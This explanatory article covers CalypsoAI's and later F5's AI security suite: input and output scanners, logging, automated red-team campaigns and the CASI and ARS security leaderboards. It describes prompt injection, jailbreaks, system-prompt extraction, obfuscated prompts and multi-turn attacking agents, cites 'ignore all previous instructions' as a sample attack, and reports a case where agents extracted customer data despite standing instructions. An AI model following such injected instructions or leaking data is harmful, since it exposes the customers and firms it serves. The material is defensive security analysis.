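# CalypsoAI's Inference Platform: Defend, Red-Team and Observe

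## What the Inference Platform is and where it came from

The Inference Platform is a suite of security software for applications built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. CalypsoAI, a start-up based in Dublin and New York, sold it under that name in 2025. The suite has three parts: Defend checks the messages going into and out of a live model, Red-Team attacks models and applications to find their weaknesses, and Observe records how people use them. F5, a Seattle company whose products run and secure business applications, bought CalypsoAI in September 2025 and now sells the technology as F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team.

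### What can go wrong with a chatbot

A bank might put a support chatbot on its website. When a customer types a question about a card fee, the bank's software combines it with standing instructions (answer politely, discuss only the bank's own products) and perhaps a few account records. The software sends all of this to a language model as one piece of text, called the prompt, and the model's response goes back to the customer. The bank's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as ordinary language, with nothing firmly separating them, and the model may act on either.

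Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in the model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, the attacker might write that the earlier rules no longer apply and that the chatbot should now list the card numbers on file. If the chatbot also processes uploaded documents, the instruction can be in one of those, so the attacker doesn't have to be the person typing.

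A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training or rules forbid. One example is a request for money-laundering advice disguised as a scene from a novel. The two overlap, and one message can be both.

Either can lead to data leakage, the release of information to someone who should not have it. Leakage can also happen without an attacker. A clumsy question may pull another customer's details into a response, and a bank employee can leak confidential figures by pasting them into a public chatbot to tidy them up.

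The risks grow when a model can act as well as talk. When CalypsoAI introduced Red-Team in early 2025, it listed worries it saw among companies using generative AI. One was that a personnel department's chatbot might reveal salaries to regular employees. Another was that attackers might trick an "agentic bank teller" into making fraudulent transfers. An agentic model carries out tasks with tools, in this case moving money.

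Ordinary security tools catch little of this. A web application firewall, the standard filter in front of a website, mostly compares incoming traffic with the patterns of known attacks, such as database code typed into a form. A prompt injection can be a polite English sentence from a customer who has logged in properly, and the attacker can rephrase it endlessly. F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, used this argument to justify the purchase of CalypsoAI: "Traditional firewalls and point solutions can't keep up." This is a sales line, but the problem is real, because the harm lies in what the message means, and a pattern filter can detect very little of that. Firewalls are still useful against other attacks, and F5 sells its AI products to run alongside them.

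Testing once before launch isn't enough either. CalypsoAI argued in the same Red-Team announcement that a safe model can become part of an unsafe application once developers connect it to private data or write code that rearranges its inputs. Suppliers also update popular models without much notice. The results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, may therefore be out of date a month later.

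### Protection at the inference layer

Inference means running a trained model. In *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI for $180 Million*, Kovacs explains "at inference" as the time when the AI is in a live, operational state. The inference layer is where the running model receives prompts and returns responses, after the developer has shaped its behavior in training. CalypsoAI built its whole suite around this layer.

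Because the platform works at the inference layer, it handles only the text that goes into and comes out of a model. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the customer doesn't have to retrain anything. One set of rules can cover a model from OpenAI, another from Meta and a third run on the customer's own machines. The security company NSFOCUS, which reviewed the suite in April 2025 under the name "The Inference Perimeter", described it as a protective layer across model types, suppliers, public and private clouds and on-premises installations. CalypsoAI's home page that year advertised the platform as "API first", meaning that a customer's own programs can call it directly through an application programming interface. The company offered it for hosted, on-premises and hybrid set-ups.

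In rough outline, the bank's application would send the customer's question to the platform, which reaches the model through a connection, the suite's term for a link to a model or application. Before the prompt reaches the model, Defend runs its scanners over it. A scanner is a rule that checks for one kind of content, such as card numbers or signs of prompt injection, and blocks, flags or redacts what it finds. A prompt that passes goes on to the model. The response comes back by the same route, and scanners can check it before the customer sees it.

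Defend also scans the model's responses, so a prompt injection that gets past the input scanners may still be caught if the response contains a card number. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) gives a similar example of Defend's use, in which a bank stops its support chatbot from disclosing credit card numbers. Observe monitors how users interact with the application and collects technical data on security incidents.

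A security team uses Red-Team to send simulated attacks to the chatbot, separately from customer conversations, before the bank opens it to the public and at intervals afterwards. If the application blocks an attack, an AI agent can change its approach and try again. Other tests check whether malicious prompts could slow or crash the application. The team uses the findings to identify rules that Defend still lacks. CalypsoAI emphasized this link between testing and protection, and the product chart on its home page even had a fourth label, "Inference Remediate", although the company generally described the suite as three products.

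Defend can only check traffic that passes through it. If a bank employee opens a public chatbot in a browser, Defend cannot check that traffic unless the bank has routed it through the platform too.

### From testing models to guarding them

Neil Serebryany co-founded CalypsoAI in Silicon Valley in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. Its early tools helped companies and governments test and validate machine-learning systems before deploying them widely, and it later moved into protecting chatbots. Paladin Capital Group, an American cybersecurity investor, led a $13 million funding round in 2020. Lockheed Martin Ventures, the defence manufacturer's investment arm, also took part.

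ChatGPT opened a different market for CalypsoAI, which in 2023 released CalypsoAI Moderator, a gateway between an organisation's staff and the language models they used. Administrators could watch usage in real time, trace costs and content to individual users, and stop employees from sending company secrets to public models. According to Paladin Capital Group, which led a further funding round of $23 million that year, banks and other financial firms, insurers and government bodies adopted it. The round brought CalypsoAI's total funding to $38.2 million.

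By May 2024 customers could also write their own scanners. SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI beefs up generative AI chatbot moderation with customizable security scanners* (2024) gives the example of a firm that wants to keep new drug formulations out of chatbot conversations. The same update extended the checks to chatbots inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. CalypsoAI thus had the scanners, live monitoring and audit trail, much of what it would sell as Defend and Observe, before either name appeared. Its emphasis moved from supervising employees' use of other companies' chatbots towards protecting applications that customers had built themselves. With Red-Team, the company returned to its original business of testing models, this time language models.

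In 2024, Donnchadh Casey replaced Serebryany as chief executive, and the company expanded in Ireland. CalypsoAI had opened its Dublin office in June 2023 with a plan to reach 50 staff within two years. The Irish Times (2024) reported in October that the office had reached that number about a year early, and that the company intended to double it over the following year and would make Dublin its joint headquarters with New York.

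The Inference Platform took its public form in the last week of February 2025. On 24 February Casey unveiled a new brand and, in CalypsoAI's words, a "unified AI security platform" to red-team, defend and observe AI systems. The three products did not all become available at that moment:

- **Defend** was already in customers' hands. CalypsoAI's first announcement of Red-Team refers back to lessons learned since Defend's launch.
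- **Observe** was part of the line-up from the rebranding onwards.
- **Red-Team** had its launch on 25 February, in CalypsoAI's *Redefining AI Security* (2025), together with a public leaderboard that ranked well-known models by how well they withstood its attacks. At that stage customers could get it only through early access. CalypsoAI set general availability for 31 March, and CalypsoAI's *April 2025 Release Brings Unparalleled Power* (2025), dated 24 April, confirms that the product was by then on general sale.

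The investment firm Crosspoint Capital invested in CalypsoAI that April, the same month the company reached the final two of the Innovation Sandbox, a contest for security start-ups. Total funding had passed $40 million by September. Little information about its customers is public. The company named two, the data-analytics firm Palantir and the packaging and branding business SGK. Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI* also mentions "multiple Fortune 500 enterprises" without naming them.

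### F5's purchase and the new names

F5 announced on 11 September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, mostly in cash. That was more than four times what the start-up had raised from investors, but a modest sum for F5, whose revenue in its latest quarter was $780 million. F5 said in the joint announcement that it expected no material effect on its revenue or operating results (CalypsoAI, 2025). F5 had bought several other small companies that year, including MantisNet, whose software monitors data traffic in cloud systems.

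CalypsoAI's software fits well with F5's existing products, which direct traffic between users and applications and filter out attacks. The software does a similar job for traffic to and from language models. F5 planned to add it to the Application Delivery and Security Platform, the bundle that includes many of F5's main products.

F5 renamed the products in stages. According to Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI*, F5 introduced F5 AI Guardrails when the deal closed. On 14 January 2026, F5 (2026) announced general availability of both AI Guardrails, which does what Defend did, and AI Red Team. F5 dropped Observe as a separate name and listed the logging and auditing of prompts and responses among the features of AI Guardrails. The red-teaming product was therefore declared generally available twice, by CalypsoAI in spring 2025 and by F5 in January 2026. F5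 said that large financial and healthcare companies were already using the two products, again without naming any.

F5 next addressed AI traffic that doesn't pass through guardrails. On 22 June 2026, F5 (2026) launched the F5 AI Security Platform and announced that it had acquired SurePath AI, a Colorado company whose software discovers which AI tools people in an organisation are using. Security teams call unapproved use "shadow AI". The software works by redirecting or analysing network traffic, so customers don't have to connect each application individually. It also classifies the purpose of each activity and traces the tools that AI agents call, including those they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software and data.

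The resulting inventory shows security teams what to test with AI Red Team and what to protect with AI Guardrails. Locoh-Donou described the same sequence to Alspach (2026) in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity*: detect the models in use, run penetration tests on them, then address the weaknesses with guardrails. F5 also added tools for setting policy and a log of every AI interaction on the platform. Customers can still run the platform in public or private clouds, on their own premises, or in air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

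In late July F5 connected AI Guardrails to NeMo Guardrails, a framework from the chip-maker NVIDIA that developers use to apply safety and security rules inside an AI application. Mitchell (2026) writes in *F5 & NVIDIA tie up on AI guardrails for production* that NVIDIA's framework continues to apply the rules within each application, while F5's software inspects the prompts and responses so that a company with many separate AI applications can enforce its policies centrally.

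F5 is now investing considerably more in the business. Bishop (2026) reported in *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* that in October 2026 F5 announced plans to double the number of salespeople who specialise in AI security and more than double its marketing effort. Alongside the plan, F5 forecast slower revenue growth and lower profit margins for the 2027 financial year, and its shares fell by about 20% on 28 October.

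## Defend and Observe: scanning, blocking and logging live traffic

### The path of a prompt

Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails*, an installation guide for the current version of Defend, traces a prompt through an example assistant for underwriters, which looks up passages in the firm's manuals before it answers. Defend checks the underwriter's question first. The assistant then finds the passages and sends them to the model with the question, and Defend checks the response on its way back. If the question or the response breaks a rule, the underwriter's application gets an error instead of an answer.

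In this layout, the passages from the manuals join the prompt after Defend has checked it. The input scanners would therefore miss an instruction an attacker had hidden in a manual, and only a check on the response could catch the result. A company can instead place the platform between its application and the model provider, the position that F5's *June 17, 2026* (2026) release notes describe. Defend then receives the prompt after the application has added the passages.

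CalypsoAI offered three settings for what each scanner does when it finds a match. Block stops the message. Audit flags the message but lets it through, which suits the first weeks of a new rule, when nobody knows how many harmless prompts it will catch. Redact replaces the matching text with asterisks and sends the rest. Several scanners may check the same prompt, and according to CalypsoAI's *Prompt History Overview (Admin Only)*, a single block is enough to stop it.

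F5's ready-made scanners for Defend check only prompts by default, according to its *July 28, 2026* (2026) release notes, which list response scanning as a new option. How much changed that month is unclear, because CalypsoAI's older documentation already described scanning in both directions. F5 recommends turning the option on only where it is needed, since responses are often much longer than prompts and scanning them adds delay and cost. It also warns that its figures for the scanners' effectiveness apply only to prompts. A bank that relies on Defend to catch card numbers in responses would need to confirm that the option is on and run its own test.

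Streaming complicates this further because the chatbot displays its answer as the model produces it, so a customer may read the beginning before the model has written the end. F5 announced streaming support in June 2026, but its release notes don't explain whether Defend scans text before passing it on.

### Keyword, regex and GenAI scanners

A keyword scanner looks for words or codes from a list, such as the names of secret projects or the product code PROD0001, which CalypsoAI's documentation uses as an example. A regex scanner looks for text that matches a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters, such as the form of an email address. CalypsoAI added both types in February 2025. Until then it had relied on GenAI for custom scanners, but its *Release notes* (2025) say that "sometimes nothing beats old-school pattern-matching" for accuracy and specificity.

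Patterns can also give wrong results. CalypsoAI's *How To Define Custom GenAI Scanners* includes a regular expression for American social security numbers. It requires nine digits, with or without dashes, and a label such as "SSN" or "TIN" (taxpayer identification number) somewhere in the same text. Requiring a label prevents many false alarms from order numbers, but it also lets "my social is 123-45-6789" through. Because the pattern ignores capitalization, a question about a tin of paint that includes a nine-digit order number would also trigger it.

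GenAI scanners are for ideas that a list of words can't cover. The customer writes a description, such as "political figures", and a language model checks whether each message fits it. The scanner can stop a prompt about Abraham Lincoln even if no one has listed his name. The software inserts the description into a fixed question about whether the text contains the thing described, and instructs the model to answer yes or no.

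CalypsoAI gives the example of a scanner for company internal information. Its description covers any mention of, or request for, internal information contained in emails, then lists decisions, reports, financial matters, legal issues and so on. The judging model receives the fixed question, this description and the prompt "Can you summarize last quarter's revenue figures for our company?" CalypsoAI evidently intends a yes, since revenue is a financial matter. But the prompt doesn't mention emails, so a model applying the description literally could reasonably return no. A yes could also be a false alarm if the company has already published its results. What the scanner catches therefore depends a good deal on how the customer words the description.

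Descriptions can't exceed 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which is somewhat under 200 English words. CalypsoAI also tells customers to leave out commands such as "block", which could confuse the judging model. The description defines only what to detect, and the customer chooses the action separately when switching the scanner on, so a team can move a scanner from audit to block without rewriting the description. CalypsoAI's *Best practices for writing GenAI scanner descriptions* recommends one topic per scanner.

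From September 2025, an AI assistant helped users with the wording. *Smarter Scanners, Stronger Security* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks to "detect or block things like credit card or ID numbers" and the assistant proposes "credit card number, ssn, passport number". The suggestion is clearer but narrower, because "ID numbers" would also have covered driving licences, so users need to read it before accepting it.

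According to CalypsoAI's documentation, only keyword and regex scanners can redact text. CalypsoAI doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a pattern match identifies the exact characters to cover with asterisks, while the other scanners only give a yes or no for the whole message. Red Hat's guide contradicts this by listing redaction as a mode for every guardrail, so a bank planning to mask card numbers with a ready-made scanner should first test whether it can.

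The judging model needs its own computing power, and for installations on a customer's own machines, Red Hat specifies a model called cai-phi-4 running on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. F5 replaced the model behind its scanners in May 2026. According to F5's *May 21, 2026* (2026) release notes, the new model handles up to 1.6 times as much traffic, accepts texts up to nine times as long and detects up to 4% more accurately. Customers had to update their GenAI scanners to benefit, while keyword and regex scanners did not change. Unlike a pattern matcher, a judging model takes the attacker's text into its prompt, so an attacker can try to write text that makes it answer no.

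### Packages, versions and enforced scanners

CalypsoAI supplied four packages of ready-made scanners. The EU AI Act package looks for practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation. The restricted topics package covers medical, financial and legal advice, and the personal data package covers card numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details.

The prompt injection package scans for attempts to override the model's instructions. In February 2025 CalypsoAI added a scanner for attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It also added a scanner for obfuscation, in which an attacker disguises a request by encoding it, misspelling it or swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. CalypsoAI had found such disguises effective in its own Red-Team attacks.

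F5's *Lab 1*, a training exercise, lists messages that the packages should block. Some are plain attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Others could come from an honest customer, such as "Tell me how to legally avoid paying taxes" or a message containing a person's email address and phone number, which someone might send when asking the bank to call back. The EU AI Act package should also block a request to explain how to classify biometric data for police surveillance, though a student might ask that for an essay. Blocking such messages won't make a company compliant with the Act, which also regulates what its AI systems do. The exercise also shows that adding a package to a project doesn't activate it, because the user has to enable its scanners separately.

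F5 has since extended the personal data package to Spanish and, in its *August 19, 2026* (2026) release, to Korean. F5 renamed scanners "guardrails" in February without changing their function, according to its *Feb 18, 2026* (2026) release notes.

Customers can edit their own scanners without affecting the live ones, because each edit creates a new version that takes effect only after someone publishes it. Different projects can run different versions of the same scanner, and F5's *Custom Scanner Versioning* (2025) adds that teams can compare versions and return to an earlier one. A bank that learns of a new jailbreak could test a stricter version of a scanner on its staff chatbot before using it with its own customers.

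An administrator can also enforce a scanner, which adds it to every project and prevents project members from editing, deleting or disabling it. When the administrator publishes a new version, the platform sends it to all projects automatically. This closes gaps in protection quickly, but a badly written update would disrupt every chatbot at once.

### Accuracy and false alarms

In April 2025 CalypsoAI announced a fivefold improvement in its scanners' latency, the delay they add to a message. It also claimed "accuracy of at least 90%" for its rebuilt personal data and prompt injection packages. The announcement included no test set, error rates, or before-and-after latency in milliseconds. A sample log entry from June 2025 in F5's *Getting prompt logs* shows a GenAI scanner taking about one second to scan "Hello world", though one sample is weak evidence of normal speed.

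Other figures also lack supporting detail. An older CalypsoAI overview promised "approximately 80% security" from the default scanners without defining the percentage. In August 2025, F5's *Outcome Analysis and How It Improves AI Threat Detection* (2025) credited Defend with blocking 97% of harmful prompts at 95% "decision accuracy" but gave no test data.

Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can be very misleading when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its scanner detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless prompts.

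| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| All prompts | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. The security team would have to open about 112 alerts for each attack it found, and block mode would stop nearly 10,000 harmless messages. Catching all 100 attacks would still leave the share of real alerts just under 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 8%. A scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on this traffic.

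Running many scanners together makes false alarms more common, because any one of them can stop a prompt. If ten scanners each blocked 1% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block nearly 10%.

The most detailed test result for the current product does not show how often it blocks harmless messages. F5 engaged the testing laboratory SecureIQLab and reported in March that AI Guardrails had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36% (F5, 2026). F5 describes all of those test cases as adversarial, so a product that blocked every message would have scored 100%. A second SecureIQLab test included harmless traffic, but it combined AI Guardrails with F5's web firewall, and F5's summary gives no separate false-alarm rate for the guardrails.

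Customers can measure the error rates themselves. CalypsoAI's *Testing scanners with a custom dataset* describes how to upload a file of prompts, each labelled as one to block or allow. The software returns a confusion matrix, which is a table like the one above, and an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. The F1 score depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the file. The scanner in the illustration would score 0.90 on a file with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but about 0.02 on the chatbot's actual traffic.

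Outcome Analysis, which CalypsoAI launched in August 2025, helps a team investigate alerts. It shows which version of a scanner acted, what content or rule violation triggered it, and which user or agent was involved. This is useful when the offending phrase is deep in a long response. F5's *AI observability* (2026) also promises "the reasoning behind the enforcement decision", but doesn't explain how the software obtains that reasoning from a judging model that answers yes or no. An explanation that a model writes afterwards can sound convincing and still misstate why the scanner acted.

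### What Observe records

Observe recorded all this activity, and F5 has moved Observe's functions into AI Guardrails. The central log, Prompt History, holds the full text of prompts and responses, with the user, the time and each scanner's result. Administrators can filter the log by date, model provider or outcome and download it as a spreadsheet. CalypsoAI suggested using the log to find out who had asked for all the salaries.

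The dashboard summarizes the log. CalypsoAI lists the number of prompts blocked in the past 30 days, their share of all prompts, the most and least used models, each provider's response time and the users with the most blocked prompts. A high share of blocked prompts could mean an attack or a scanner that blocks legitimate prompts, and the team would have to read individual log entries to tell which.

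CalypsoAI's *Inference Observe* product page also advertises automatic flags for AI applications that break company policy or regulations, but it doesn't explain what evidence triggers a flag. Observe could send its data to SIEM systems (which gather security alerts from across a company), SOAR tools (which automate the response) and ticketing software. The page gives no data formats or worked examples for these integrations, so the public documentation of Observe is much less detailed than that of Defend's scanners.

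The log can itself expose sensitive data. If Defend blocks a prompt because it contains a card number, administrators can still see the complete prompt in the log. CalypsoAI's guides to the log don't give a retention period or specify whether redaction applies to the stored copy. The log has also contained errors, which matters to a bank that wants to give its logs to an auditor. In August 2026, F5 fixed a fault that showed a blocked outcome while marking the prompt as passed.

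F5's current version covers AI agents in more depth. F5 advertises logs of their system prompts, reasoning and tool calls, which would let an investigator trace the bank teller agent's steps from a customer's request to the transfer it made. Like Observe before it, the logging feature can record only traffic that passes through the platform or that another program submits for scanning.

### Connections to NVIDIA and other software

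The integration with NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, which F5 announced on 29 July 2026, gives applications another way to use the scanners. It is generally available. F5 (2026) says that companies already using NVIDIA's framework can add F5's central inspection without changing application code, and can update or replace either product independently. As Mitchell points out, they can also switch language models without changing the security layer. F5's announcement gives no figures for added delay or any improvement in detection.

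MuleSoft, whose software connects business applications, has built a similar link into its gateway for AI traffic. The gateway sends each prompt and response to F5 for a verdict and enforces the result itself. If F5's service fails or returns no verdict, the gateway rejects the request by default, so a fault in the scanners takes the chatbot offline. Customers can instead set the gateway to let these requests through, which keeps the chatbot running but leaves its messages unchecked.

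## Red-Team: how the automated attacks and the security scores work

### Running a campaign

To start a Red-Team campaign, the user connects the platform to a target. The target can be a bare model, such as one from the public library Hugging Face, which the user connects by entering its name and an access key. Since February 2025, the target can also be a finished application, such as a chatbot. CalypsoAI added this option so that a team could attack an application and the model inside it in the same campaign and compare the results.

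The comparison helps locate a weakness. If the bank's model refuses nearly every attack when tested alone, but the chatbot built on it fails to resist many of them, the fault probably lies in something the bank added, such as its instructions, the documents the chatbot looks up or the code that rearranges customers' questions. Switching to another model might not help. If the chatbot does better than the bare model, the bank's additions are protecting it, and the bank should test again before changing them. The report also averages the scores of all connections, which can hide the difference, since a model at 95 and a chatbot at 55 average 75.

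Next, the user chooses the attacks. From April 2025, a single campaign could include every type of attack. By default, CalypsoAI selected the latest pack of signature attacks with all its attack methods. Users had to switch on operational attacks. Attacks tailored to their own application needed at least one custom intent, and an Agentic Warfare campaign could have at most five.

Custom intents cover dangers that are too specific for a general library. F5 (2026) gives the examples of a healthcare chatbot that gains a symptom checker and a financial agent that gains the ability to start wire transfers. A multinational company might also test the same contract tool against the EU AI Act in one region and a different privacy standard in another. For the bank, a custom intent could be to make the chatbot reveal another customer's card number.

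A campaign takes between 30 minutes and several hours, according to F5's training exercise *Lab 3*, and the customer pays for the model usage. The platform marks each attack as successful or unsuccessful. Because there are thousands of replies to check, it presumably uses an evaluation model, a language model that reads each reply and decides whether the attacker got what they wanted. CalypsoAI and F5 don't identify this model or give its error rate in their descriptions of the product.

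Even a small error rate could distort the results, as it can with Defend's scanners. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, wrongly marking 1% of the others as successes would nearly double the count. Marking successful attacks as failures would hide weaknesses. Some replies are hard to classify, such as those that sound cooperative but contain nothing an attacker could use.

The report opens with a summary and recommendations. It then breaks down the successful attacks by category, such as violence or illegal acts, and gives separate results for each custom intent. Users can also open the raw data, which lists every attack. In F5's exercise, trainees filter this list for successes, work out why one succeeded, and decide which findings the team must fix before launch and which it can monitor. Reading the replies is also the obvious way to catch the evaluation model's mistakes.

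Customers can schedule campaigns to repeat, for example every month. Some of F5's customers have built the tests into their software release process, so that a new version of a model triggers a new campaign.

### Four types of attack

Signature attacks are ready-made messages, each sent once. Some use persuasion and others disguise their wording. Every customer can run the same pack, so the results can be compared across models, but the messages are not tailored to any particular bank's chatbot.

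Red-Team can also write single-turn attacks that pursue a custom intent, meaning a goal the customer chooses. CalypsoAI called these agent attack prompts. They use the same general methods as signature attacks, and each attempt still ends with the chatbot's first reply.

In Agentic Warfare, an AI agent carries on the conversation. SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025) describes an agent that tests a bank's support chatbot by trying to trick it into disclosing credit card numbers. If the chatbot refuses, the agent can use the refusal to choose its next message. This is closer to how a determined attacker behaves, but the attack is harder to repeat exactly because a slightly different reply can change what the agent sends next.

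CalypsoAI's *Securing Generative AI* (2025) describes one such test, on a customer service system whose standing instructions forbade it to disclose personal data. The agents extracted sensitive customer data anyway. CalypsoAI doesn't name the model or the customer, or say how many attempts failed, so the case is evidence that written instructions can fail, but it doesn't show how often.

Operational attacks test whether someone could slow the system, crash it or make its owner pay for large amounts of unnecessary computing. They are off by default. CalypsoAI doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a successful test could disrupt a working service. A bank would be wise to run these attacks on a separate copy of its chatbot.

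### The monthly packs and Agentic Fingerprints

In March 2025 CalypsoAI still listed attack strategies invented by AI agents as future work. By August, according to CalypsoAI's *Agentic Signature Attack Packs* (2025), an agent was producing monthly packs of attack prompts in a "fully automated" process. The agent researches new attack techniques and possible vulnerabilities. It then generates prompts, tests them against real models and packages the most effective ones for customers, who receive more than 10,000 new prompts a month.

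CalypsoAI doesn't specify which models the agent practises on, or how effective a prompt must be to get into the pack. Both choices could affect the scores. A pack of prompts that worked against one company's models may be unusually hard on those models and miss weaknesses in another company's. The monthly changes keep the test current but make it difficult to compare a score from March with one from August.

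Agentic Fingerprints are a record of what the attacking agent did during Agentic Warfare. CalypsoAI's *Inference Red-Team* product page describes a visual trace of each decision the agent makes, the reason for it and how the agent carries out the attack. F5 now describes the feature as a step-by-step explanation in plain language. In the bank example, the trace could show which reply gave the agent a useful clue and how the agent changed its approach, so developers know which part of the conversation to fix. The messages are solid evidence, but the agent's stated reasons call for the same caution as F5's explanations of scanner decisions.

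### CASI, the score for signature attacks

The attack success rate is the simplest way to score a model. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the rate is 5%. CalypsoAI argued that this treats all successes as equally serious, and developed CASI to account for three factors:

- **Severity** is the harm a successful attack could cause. CalypsoAI contrasts opening a bicycle lock with obtaining nuclear launch codes.
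- **Complexity** is how sophisticated the attack has to be. A model that gives way to a plain request is less secure than one that gives way only to elaborate attacks.
- **Defensive breaking point** is the easiest route to a successful attack. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) defines it as the path of least resistance and the minimum computing resources the attacker needs.

SiliconANGLE illustrates severity with two models that have the same attack success rate. One leaks information from its training data, and the other only has brief delays. The model that leaks data should get a lower score.

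Models are harder to rank when one has more severe failures but the other is easier to attack. Suppose two models each fail 50 of 1,000 tests. Model A reveals card numbers, but only under elaborate attacks, while Model B produces mild insults whenever someone asks. On an invented scale from 1 to 10, Model A's failures score 9 for severity and 2 for ease of attack, and Model B's score 2 and 9. Multiplying the two scores gives both models a penalty of 18 per failure. Giving severity slightly more weight makes A look worse, and giving ease slightly more weight makes B look worse.

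The weights therefore matter a great deal, but F5's explanation of its method doesn't include the weights, a formula, or how F5 grades the severity of a reply. So outsiders can't recalculate a CASI score or check how far a ranking depends on these choices. F5's *LLM evaluation* (2025) promises published scoring methods, but it also only describes the factors.

In February 2025 CalypsoAI divided the scale into four bands:

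| CASI | Label | CalypsoAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–69 | Critical | Vulnerable to the most basic attacks; not recommended for live use |
| 70–85 | Warning | Test further and add safeguards before live use |
| 85–99 | Good | Vulnerable only to the most complex attacks, which may still matter |
| 100 | Perfect | No vulnerabilities found; test again with the latest pack |

A score of exactly 85 falls into two bands. More importantly, CASI counts only signature attacks, so the bank's chatbot could score 100 and still reveal a card number to an attacking agent after a long conversation.

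### ARS, the score for adaptive attacks

CalypsoAI developed ARS to cover these longer attacks. In F5's *When high scores aren't enough* (2025), James White, then CalypsoAI's chief technology officer, describes a test in which attack agents pursued five malicious goals against each model. Alibaba's Qwen3 had come fifth on CASI, but the agents achieved all five goals against it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led both rankings, resisted three of the five. Qwen3's contrasting results are a good reason to have a second score, although five goals are a small sample.

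ARS also runs from 0 to 100 and has three dimensions. Required sophistication is how skilled the attacker must be. Defensive endurance is how long the system can hold out as the attacks adapt. Counter-intelligence is whether the system gives away useful clues when it blocks an attack. Two chatbots might both protect the card numbers, but one that explains which words triggered its refusal would help the attacker with the next attempt. F5 publishes no weights for these dimensions either.

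F5 describes ARS as a test of a whole AI system, including its agents and the tools that retrieve its data. But the public leaderboard lists ARS scores for individual models, and F5's explanation of the method doesn't describe the system around them. A bank can use the ranking to narrow its choice of model, but it would need to run its own campaign to learn how well its chatbot resists attacks.

The two scores can disagree in either direction. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 91.04 on ARS but only 58 on CASI. F5 treats the scores as separate, complementary signals. The gap may also arise because a weak model sometimes frustrates an attacker through incompetence. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 16% on F5's capability benchmarks.

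### The leaderboards

CalypsoAI's first leaderboard, in February 2025, ranked a dozen models on CASI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.25, ahead of Microsoft's Phi4-14B with 94.25 and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 93.45. OpenAI's GPT-4o came fourth with 75.06, well inside the "warning" band. ARS came later. F5 Labs, F5's research group, now publishes both rankings.

The leaderboard also includes two figures that combine security with price or capability. Cost of security compares a model's price with its CASI score. The risk-to-performance ratio is supposed to show the trade-off between security and capability. All ten entries in the August 2026 CASI table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* fit a weighted average of 60% CASI and 40% capability, rather than a ratio. For example, Claude Fable 5 has a CASI score of 98.01 and capability of 59.9%, which gives 0.6 × 0.9801 + 0.4 × 0.599, or 0.83, the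 published figure. A model with a mediocre security score can therefore still get a high value if it is capable enough.

Fable 5 entered the leaderboard in first place in August 2026, after Anthropic had retrained the safety classifier that screens its use. In September it scored 98.03, according to F5's *LLM evaluation*, a post dated June 2025 and since updated. The post also compares xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, which scored 70.28 and 45.20 in the August test. F5 Labs (2026) found Grok 4.5 to be the least secure model on the board in that test, despite its greater capability.

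An outside test supports the broad contrast between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. In July the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 broke for under $300.

The apparent decline from Grok 4.3 to 4.5 is less certain. In July, Grok 4.3 had scored only 16.25, as F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports, and compared with that figure Grok 4.5 would be a large improvement. Other models' scores also rose sharply between the two tests:

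| Model | CASI, July 2026 | CASI, August 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | +4.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | +4.86 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-3 Ultra | 83.68 | 94.65 | +10.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.68 | +15.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | +28.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | +54.03 |

F5 usually attributes such swings to suppliers updating a model without changing its name. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) found that the scores of several date-stamped Claude releases moved by less than 2.5 points between February and May. Over the same period, the score of a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which F5 gives as an example of a model updated in this way, moved by 55.7 points.

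This explanation doesn't fit Nemotron-3 Ultra and GLM-5.2 well, because anyone can download these models, and a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. F5 may have used a hosting service that changed the models' settings, but so many scores rose together that a change in the test seems more likely. New attacks, a different evaluation model or new scoring weights could each have raised the scores. F5 tells customers that a score can fall from about 93 to between 73 and 77 because "the underlying model shifted". Customers should ask whether the test changed too.

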